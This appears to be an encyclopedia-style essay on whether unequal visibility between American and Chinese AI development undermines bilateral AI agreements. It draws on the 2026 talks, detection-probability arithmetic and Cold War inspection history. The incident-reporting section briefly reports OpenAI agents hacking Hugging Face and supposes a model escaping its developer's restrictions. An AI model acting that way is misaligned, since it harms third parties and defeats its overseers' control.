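# Asymmetric transparency between American and Chinese AI development

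## The claim and the talks it bears on

Asymmetric transparency is a difference in how much outsiders can learn about the same activity in two countries. In arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), the two countries are the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. American developers work among reporters, courts, securities regulators and employees who can quit and talk. Chinese developers work under a one-party state that censors the press and keeps much government business secret. Critics of AI agreements with China often conclude that such an agreement would restrain only one side. Their reasoning runs in three steps:

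1. If the United States broke an AI agreement, the breach would become public through the press, a leak, a mandatory disclosure or a company filing.
2. If China broke the same agreement, official secrecy would keep the breach hidden.
3. So a pledge that both governments make binds only the United States.

Transparency here covers whatever outsiders can learn, with or without the owner's consent. Defecting means breaking a pledge while appearing to keep it. Verification means checking whether a party keeps its pledge, either by methods both sides have accepted or by one side's own means. Both premises concern detection probability, the chance that someone notices a breach within a given time, which is rarely zero or one. The conclusion also depends on the seldom-stated assumption that governments keep AI pledges mainly because they fear exposure. But a government may keep a pledge because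 the promised conduct suits it.

### Who makes the argument

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* appeared in May 2026, a week before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed talks and a crisis hotline but opposed any binding limits that might result. It cited two earlier treaties as warnings. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a vast weapons programme. The institute argued that limits on AI risk both outcomes because "a compliant AI research program is indistinguishable from one that violates" a treaty.

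Only the Soviet case involves secrecy, because Japan withdrew openly. If nobody can tell a compliant programme from a cheating one, an American breach would stay hidden too. The asymmetry that worries R Street comes from willingness to cheat, since a party that keeps its word loses to one that breaks it. This argument differs from the one about leaks and a free press, and is in tension with it, because the more outsiders can learn about American AI, the easier it is to tell compliance from violation.

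Writing about trade rather than AI, the Chinese dissident Jianli Yang (2025) described an "asymmetry in verifiability" in the truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. In Yang's account, American concessions were transparent and measurable, while Chinese pledges were vague and hard to monitor. Part of that gap comes from Chinese secrecy, and Yang cites a record of partial compliance going back to China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. But part of it comes from what each side promised. Tariff rates are easy to look up, but there is no way to measure whether a leader is working "very hard" to stop the flow of fentanyl, which is how Trump described what he expected of Xi. The same promise from an American president would be just as hard to check.

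American officials treat some Chinese conduct as detectable. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, publicly accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. The episode is weak evidence about hidden breaches in general, because distillation involves sending queries to American companies' models, where the companies can look for it. It does show that detecting something is a separate problem from getting the other side to admit it.

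Chinese writers on the talks complain more about containment than about American concealment. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian objects to Washington's habit of treating AI as a race to win. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that *mutual* transparency will be hard to achieve soon, and that problems of verification and trust complicate any dialogue about them. On this view, both countries are opaque, at least in military matters.

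### Compute, chips and open models

R Street also says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its capability. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and there are often many billions of them. But people who want limits on AI usually propose measuring compute instead. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips.

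Analysts measure training runs in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. They commonly compare chips with the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. They convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total processing power. Nvidia's later H200 has more memory but about the same processing power, so it counts as roughly one H100e.

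These units connect hardware to training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The run comes to

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A promise to keep training runs below a certain number of FLOP is therefore roughly a promise to limit how many chips work together and for how long. Chips, buildings and power lines are physical, so an outsider might be able to count them. R Street's objection still partly holds, because better methods get more capability out of the same compute, and because counting chips does not show how they were used. A developer can use the same chips to train one large model or to answer millions of customers.

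The United States also already limits China's access to compute through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to Chinese buyers. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because the country was trying to build its own (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Days earlier the Commerce Department had moved to tighten the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The controls give American officials a reason to track chips bound for China and some Chinese buyers a reason to hide them.

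An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and test it. (Many writers call this "open source", which strictly also requires publishing the code and details of the training data.) MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) observed in July, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that almost all of China's models are open. This doesn't fit well with the picture of a closed China and an open America, since several of the strongest American models are available only through their makers' own services. But open weights also let users remove safeguards without the developer's knowledge, and they reveal nothing about the models a company keeps private.

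### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Before the 2026 talks, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The push to resume talks came in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly.

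Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. The American side has published no written record of that discussion. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The public details come from spokesmen. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

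The September outcomes are better documented. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place during that month's trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and this time both governments published texts.

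AI is the seventh item on the Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026), matches this almost word for word, except that it uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange "by" November rather than in November.

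Neither text commits anyone to much. The American one does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

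Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a general remark from Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention weapons or any agreement about them. Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of the month, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

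It is uncertain whether the November dialogue took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described it as scheduled for that month, and no announcement of a meeting had come to light by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Four kinds of pledge

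How much unequal visibility matters depends on what the two countries have promised. Proposals for US-China agreements on AI fall into four kinds, and the 2026 talks have touched on three.

| Kind of pledge | Typical promise | What a breach would be | Nearest outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | No training run above a set number of FLOP | A larger run, declared as something else or not declared at all | None |
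| Limits on military use | No major attack without a human decision | A system that can launch one by itself | The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it |
| Safety testing | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Skipped, weakened or falsified tests | Talk of sharing best practices, with no duty to test |
| Incident reporting | Prompt warning of serious AI accidents or attacks | Silence | A channel, with no public threshold for using it |

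R Street most fears limits on training, which neither government has agreed to. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, does want safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves want only a regular exchange between technical experts, with no negotiation. So the claim about asymmetric transparency applies most strongly to an agreement to limit training, which does not yet exist. Such an agreement would also be the easiest of the four to check from outside, because large training runs need so much hardware.

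The military pledge is nearly impossible to verify. Whether a weapon waits for a person's approval depends on its software and its operators' orders, and outsiders can see neither. Inconsistent wording makes verification even harder. In a single interview, Bessent spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then in "major military actions", then in launching a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate only the broadest version. American openness helps little, since a Chinese analyst cannot read the Pentagon's command software either.

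A pledge can be worth making even if it cannot be verified. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither the United States nor China made its restraint over nuclear weapons conditional on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge and said so, which means that American compliance would not have been a mistake even if China had secretly broken its pledge. This reasoning applies less well to conventional weapons, where a force that removes humans from decisions may act faster than one that keeps them involved.

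Safety testing is only partly visible to foreigners. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they can test the model themselves and compare the results with the developer's. They cannot see whether the developer ran its tests before release, or what it found in models it never released. In the Caixin essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

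A test call can establish that an incident-reporting channel works, and a caller will know if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Silence about an incident is harder to judge. Until the two governments define which incidents count, staying silent breaks no promise. Even with a definition, whether anyone learned of an unreported incident would depend much on who was harmed. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company and the incident became public. If a model escaped its restrictions inside its developer's own network, in either country, there might be no outside witness.

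The dialogue requires little of either side beyond attendance, which anyone can confirm. It may still help Washington fill gaps in its knowledge of Chinese AI. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that the talks offer valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

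## How unequal visibility affects an agreement

Whether a secret breach pays depends on how likely exposure is and on what exposure costs. Suppose a government has promised to keep its training runs below a limit and is thinking of going over it in secret. If nobody notices, it gains G, perhaps a better model than its rival has. If the other side notices, it loses L through sanctions, retaliation or the collapse of an agreement it values. With p as the detection probability, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and that is below zero when

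p > G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 3, the threshold is 1/4, so a chance of exposure above 25 per cent deters cheating, even though most breaches might go unnoticed.

Suppose instead that an American breach has a 90 per cent chance of being detected and a Chinese breach only 40 per cent. With these stakes the gap makes no difference, because both figures are above 25 per cent and neither government has a reason to cheat. If the Chinese figure drops to 15 per cent, Beijing gains by cheating but Washington still does not, and the complaint about one-sided restraint is correct. An American negotiator therefore needs to know whether the chance of detection in China is above China's own threshold, and that does not depend on how easily outsiders can see into the United States.

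The detection probability needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from cheating relative to the loss from being caught. If the gain is nine times the loss, only a probability above 90 per cent will deter it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards call for a similar probability, roughly 90 per cent, of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive will consider the gain from cheating very large. A government that would keep to the limit anyway, for its own safety, gains nothing by cheating and does not need to be monitored.

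Nobody can measure G or L, so in practice politicians decide how much detection is enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology.

Detection also has to come in time. If outsiders have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a breach within a year, and the chance is the same each day, they have only about a 36 per cent chance of noticing it within 100 days, which is long enough for a large training run. If the yearly chance is 20 per cent, the 100-day chance is about 6 per cent. Daley says that a system which finds a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Late detection also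 reduces L, because the cheater keeps the model.

### What silence is worth

How much an analyst's suspicion of cheating falls after finding no breach depends on p, the chance that a year of watching exposes a cheat. Suspicion might start at 20 per cent, which means the other side is cheating in 20 of every 100 such cases. With no false alarms and a p of 80 per cent, a year of watching exposes 16 cheats and leaves 4 among the 84 cases where nothing turned up, so the suspicion falls to about 5 per cent. With no false alarms and a p of 20 per cent, it exposes only 4 cheats and leaves 16 among 96 cases, so the suspicion falls only to about 17 per cent.

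Secrecy also hurts an honest government, because years of compliance earn it little credit. If a violation had a 20 per cent chance of being detected each year, five years without a detection would reduce the suspicion to about 8 per cent. This applies only if each year brings a new chance of detection, which a permanent blind spot does not. Silence is also common in AI for reasons unrelated to any pledge. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) notes that neither government, nor the companies in either country, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints.

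A government can go on believing that another is cheating even when it finds no direct evidence, as the United States did with Iraq. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. By 2002 the agencies based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programmes well before, so analysts did not expect to find direct evidence even if the programmes continued. Finding nothing therefore does little to change an analyst's mind. For example, one who is 80 per cent sure of cheating, and thinks a year's search has a 10 per cent chance of detecting any, will still be 78 per cent sure after the search finds nothing.

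The same figures help determine whether to stay in an agreement. If p is 80 per cent and a year passes with no cheating detected, the odds are 20 to 1 that the other side is complying. Staying in is then worthwhile unless undetected cheating would do more than 20 times as much harm as mutual compliance does good. If p is 20 per cent, the odds are only 5 to 1. Staying in an agreement to report accidents would clearly be worthwhile at either level, because a breach would do little harm. Staying in an agreement to limit training might not be worthwhile at either level if a secret lead could decide the competition permanently.

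### Several weak channels

Several sources of information about Chinese AI can reach the threshold together, even if none reaches it alone. If three sources each have an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore about 66 per cent.

Channels catch fewer breaches together when they share a weakness. Satellite images, electricity records and building permits can all reveal a large new data centre, but a government that spreads a training run over ordinary commercial sites may defeat all three at once. If it succeeds half the time, and each channel independently catches 60 per cent of breaches the rest of the time, each channel catches 30 per cent overall and the three together catch 47 per cent. Three fully independent channels with the same 30 per cent average would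 catch 66 per cent. Where the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, the threshold for deterrence is 50 per cent, so this difference determines whether cheating is worthwhile. In the extreme case, three newspapers repeat one leak, and the second and third add nothing to the chance of detection.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI treaties, also conclude that combining independent methods raises the chance of finding undeclared computing sites. The most developed plan of this sort comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who propose six "largely independent" layers:

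- security features inside AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that record, for example, how much power the chips draw
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues suggest that only the last of these may be feasible without the other side's help. They treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements, ranking them below all six layers. The layers are also less independent in a police state than in theory, because a security service that frightens off whistleblowers will also frighten interviewees and potential spies.

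### False alarms from an open society

The calculations so far assume that an innocent country never looks guilty. That assumption fits a closed country better than one where officials, companies and reporters contradict each other every day. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between states, from the War of 1812 to the 1969 border dispute between China and the Soviet Union. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of the seven, but four led to war. Finel and Lord found that transparency often made matters worse. Its effect was unclear in the case of the First World War, and in one crisis a lack of transparency seemed to let tensions ease.

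The 1967 crisis between Israel and Egypt is the most relevant case, because only Israel was open. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could read Israeli leaders' belligerent statements in the press, along with reports that the Israeli public was divided over how to respond. He concluded that he could safely draw out the crisis. There was so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. Britain and France both had free presses when they quarrelled over the Upper Nile in 1898. Newspapers in each country printed unauthorised views and played up the harshest ones. Secret diplomacy helped to contain the quarrel, but the quarrel ended only when France accepted a humiliating defeat.

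Seven crises are a small sample, and a study of crises leaves out disputes that openness may have settled early. The misreadings also concerned intentions, which are harder to judge than the number of ships or AI chips a country has. Finel and Lord's later book, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*, defines transparency to cover "governmental preferences, intentions, and capabilities" together (quoted in Comor's 2002 review). For AI pledges, it helps to consider intentions and capabilities separately, because a foreign analyst can learn a good deal about American capabilities from open sources and still be misled about intentions by a senator's speech or an executive's boast.

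Because some reports of cheating are false alarms, American openness shows compliance more reliably than it shows cheating. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States is cheating in a given year. The press would report a real breach 90 per cent of the time, but 30 per cent of honest years would also produce a story that looks like a breach. In 100 such years, the analyst would see 18 true stories and 24 false ones, so a story raises the estimate only to 43 per cent. A year with no story lowers it to about 3 per cent.

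False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant party faces false alarms with probability f, and loses L each time, the threshold becomes (G + fL) / (G + L). With G at 1 and L at 3, increasing f from zero to 20 per cent raises the threshold from 25 to 40 per cent. Coe and Vaynman likewise note that frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain.

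### Seeing, proving and stopping

The claim that an American breach "would come out" conflates three events: someone notices the breach, someone convinces other people that it happened, and someone with enough power makes the government stop.

Intelligence agencies often detect a violation without being able to prove it to others. Baker and colleagues write that a drawback of intelligence work is that third parties find its results hard to check. Publishing the evidence can also cut off the source, since a government that learns which message its rival intercepted will change how it communicates. When American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation in September 2026, Beijing called the charge groundless. A leaked American document is easier to test, because reporters can call the people it names and a court may order the company to produce the original.

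The two political systems differ most in how a breach can be stopped. In the United States, Congress can cut off money, a judge can issue an injunction, and newspapers can make a policy too embarrassing to continue, all without any action by China. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, Schultz separates two theories of how democracy affects international crises. Institutions may restrain a leader, or they may reveal to foreigners what the leader is prepared to do. An AI agreement could rely on one effect without the other. For example, everyone might know about an American breach that no American institution could end.

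Domestic enforcement also requires a rule to enforce. The understandings of September 2026 created no American statute, so a judge would have no rule to apply if the White House ignored them. China can also enforce an agreement domestically against companies, since Beijing can punish a firm that breaks a pledge against the government's wishes. But when the central government itself orders the breach, no Chinese court or newspaper is likely to hinder it.

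Deterrence depends on how often outsiders notice a breach, prove it and get a serious response. If they notice 80 per cent of one government's breaches, prove half of those and get a serious response to half of the proven ones, that government faces consequences for only 20 per cent of its breaches. If they notice only 40 per cent of another government's breaches but succeed 90 per cent of the time at each later step, it faces consequences for about 32 per cent. If deterrence requires at least a 25 per cent chance of consequences, only the second government is deterred, even though outsiders notice half as large a share of its breaches.

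The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that American governments are usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations by others because they want to protect the arms-control process. In the model, this reluctance makes L, the cheater's loss from exposure, small. If L is only a quarter of what the cheater gains by cheating, the detection threshold is 80 per cent, and modest improvements in visibility will not help. Washington does sometimes name Chinese offenders, as in the distillation accusation, but being named does them little harm unless penalties follow. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey covers detection but does not specify what response would deter cheating.

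### Why states refuse to be watched

A closed country could solve the problem by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments so rarely do. In their model one state may arm in secret and another tries to monitor it. The arming state pays a cost k in each period for a chance λ of success, and monitoring exposes the attempt with probability τ. Success reveals itself. Leaving out the discounting of later periods, the state keeps the agreement if

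[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λW − k.

The bracket on the left is the chance of exposure, whether by monitoring or through success. S is the value the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race, which a cheater stands to lose. W is the gain from success relative to being caught. If S is 1, W is 3 and k is 0.1, monitoring must succeed about 11 per cent of the time when λ is 10 per cent, and 37.5 per cent of the time when λ is 20 per cent. Faster cheating therefore requires closer monitoring, while a more valuable agreement requires less. The assumption that success exposes the cheater fits AI poorly, since a company can use a new model internally without announcing it.

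Coe and Vaynman derive two limits from this. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state gains a military advantage it would choose to exploit. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the level of monitoring needed to deter cheating is below the level that would give the watching state such an advantage. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

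They use the second limit to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had already penetrated inspection teams while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons, even though there were none to find.

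On this account, the naval treaties of the 1920s, which the R Street Institute cites as a warning, succeeded at least in monitoring. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them, so the treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft failed because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and Britain feared that inspections would show how poorly armed it was. Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance while revealing less about other weapons. For the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time and accepted narrower access, along with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles.

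Coe and Vaynman rely largely on officials' beliefs to judge how dangerous inspections were, and officials may exaggerate the danger of a treaty they dislike. But their argument implies that inspections are riskier for a closed country such as China. Inspectors of civilian sites there may stumble on military weaknesses, corruption or dissent in the army, while in a country with a free press they learn little that they could not have read. Secrecy thus limits what outsiders can see for themselves and also makes Beijing less willing to show them more. Critics of an agreement can make a stronger case from this than from China's secrecy alone.

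AI data centres complicate the contrast. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the mix of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for arms control. Daley draws on it to place AI between missile silos, which are fixed and distinctive, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster of chips is big and uses a lot of power, but it may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers at different times. A rival could learn from its logs how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a company trains its best models, so American companies and agencies would also have reasons to refuse access. Daley also expects better AI analysis to make the problem worse, since tools that find a forbidden run in the data can extract other secrets too. A wary government then hands over less, which makes its rival more suspicious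 and leads it to ask for more.

### What outsiders could observe

The value of p depends on the pledge as much as on the country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find that states can learn the broad outline of each other's activities without each other's cooperation, such as how much they invest in chips and power, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the checks that cooperation would add, from cameras in data centres to repeating part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust.

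| Kind of pledge | Visible without the other side's help | Visible with its help | Hardest to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Large data centres, power supplies, some chip purchases | Chip counts, usage logs, repeats of declared runs | One run spread over many small sites |
| Limits on military use | Some weapons and exercises, published doctrine | Perhaps demonstrations of the controls | Whether software waits for a human decision in combat |
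| Safety testing | Behaviour of released models, published results | Tests on the developer's actual model under agreed security | Skipped tests and unreleased models |
| Incident reporting | Accidents that harm outsiders, unanswered calls | Staff interviews, protected whistleblowers | An accident that stays inside one organisation |

Harack and colleagues rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect the rating for regulating AI weapons to rise only from "very limited" to "limited", and the rating for jointly detecting AI emergencies to rise from "no" to "maybe". They consider sharing knowledge about risks already feasible, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. These ratings are expert forecasts, and engineers have not yet built much of the equipment they depend on or tested it against attack.

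Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about training limits. If large training runs were banned, a cheating state would probably split the work across sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. The main difficulty with safety tests is confirming that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses.

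## The Cold War version of the argument

American officials made this argument about the Soviet Union long before anyone made it about Chinese AI. In *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of 1950, President Harry Truman's advisers doubted that any system for monitoring an agreement to abolish atomic weapons could guarantee notice of a violation if one party acted in bad faith. Even reasonable assurance would require international ownership of the dangerous plants, plus inspectors with "continuous unlimited freedom of access to all parts of the Soviet Union". Delay would make cheating easier, because the more bomb material the Soviet Union produced before an agreement, the more it could leave out of its declaration.

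The advisers recognised that, even under equal rules, opening up to inspectors would have "a far greater impact on the USSR than on the United States". They did not think the Soviet system could tolerate it without loosening.

President Dwight Eisenhower offered Moscow an equal rule of this kind at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The two countries would exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The offer, made in Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), soon became known as Open Skies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it at the buffet that evening. According to Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only fill in what each side's intelligence services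 already half knew. His objection had some merit, because the American services had far more to fill in. Eisenhower lent it some support when he told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good photographs of enemy positions.

The United States then took the photographs without permission. *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* explains that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Dulles directed, continued with its U-2 spy plane after Moscow rejected Open Skies. Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. Eisenhower defended the flights by pointing to a Soviet "fetish of secrecy and concealment" in a press conference excerpted in the WPA Film Library's *Speeches of Eisenhower*. Secretary of State Christian Herter had already complained that Soviet leaders enjoyed "almost complete access to the open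 societies of the free world" while keeping their own "tightly closed".

Herter made this complaint in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1960), where he also falsely said that individual missions did not need the president's authorisation. Eisenhower had approved the flights over Soviet territory himself. Although the United States was an open society, its government had kept those flights secret from the American public for nearly four years, even though Soviet radar operators had detected them.

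President John F. Kennedy made the argument on different grounds in a broadcast on 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1958, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests, after what Kennedy described as many months of secret preparation. He ruled out another moratorium without inspections because "in a society of free choice" the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

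This argument is about the ability to stay ready to cheat, not about leaks or a free press. It applies poorly to AI, because engineers can work on permitted models and remain ready to start a forbidden training run. The Soviet Union also hid only its preparations for breaking the nuclear test moratorium, and announced on the radio on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing.

### Three inspections or seven

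By then the three governments had been trying for years to agree a permanent ban. They could detect most explosions in the atmosphere or under water from outside the testing country. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962) therefore called for an international organisation with the power to visit a limited number of suspicious sites. Time's *world test ban chronology*, Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) and a newspaper report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, trace how the two sides bargained over the number of visits a year.

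| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | Underground ban set aside | None |

A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally, without an interpreter, to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side concluded that Washington would accept between two and four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions without earthquakes. Khrushchev wrote to accept the lower offer, but Kennedy denied that anyone had made it.

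Inspectors choosing sites at random would have missed most secret tests, whether they made three visits a year or seven. If instruments left 50 shocks a year unexplained and one was a secret test, the inspectors would find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. Three visits would then deter only a government that stood to lose about 16 times as much from exposure as it gained from the test. With seven visits, the loss would have to be at least six times the gain. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious shocks first. Kennedy told Khrushchev that a shock in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious. But a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley recalls that opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult and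 risky it would be.

Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies. Kennedy said he would accept any reasonable restrictions on the inspectors' journey to a site, so long as they could confirm where they were and examine the area. The Soviets also offered three automatic seismic stations on their territory. Kennedy replied that all three sites lay outside the most earthquake-prone regions, where such stations would be most useful. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* quotes a message from the spring of 1963 in which the Western leaders told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve".

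Khrushchev settled the question of inspections on 15 July by withdrawing his offer to allow them, as the American envoy Averell Harriman reported in a cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests that month.

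The dispute over inspections may not have been the real obstacle. *The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that the official record of 40 years of talks would lead a reader to conclude that compliance was by far the biggest problem, and that this conclusion would be "highly misleading". Each side had other reasons to hesitate. In 1961 the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin defended the new tests by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons, and some of Kennedy's military advisers had wanted to resume testing before Moscow did.

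### What stayed hidden, and for how long

The National Institute for Public Policy was still arguing in August 2026 that authoritarian states hostile to the West typically violate arms-control limits. Cold War violations tended to stay hidden much longer when there was nothing large to see.

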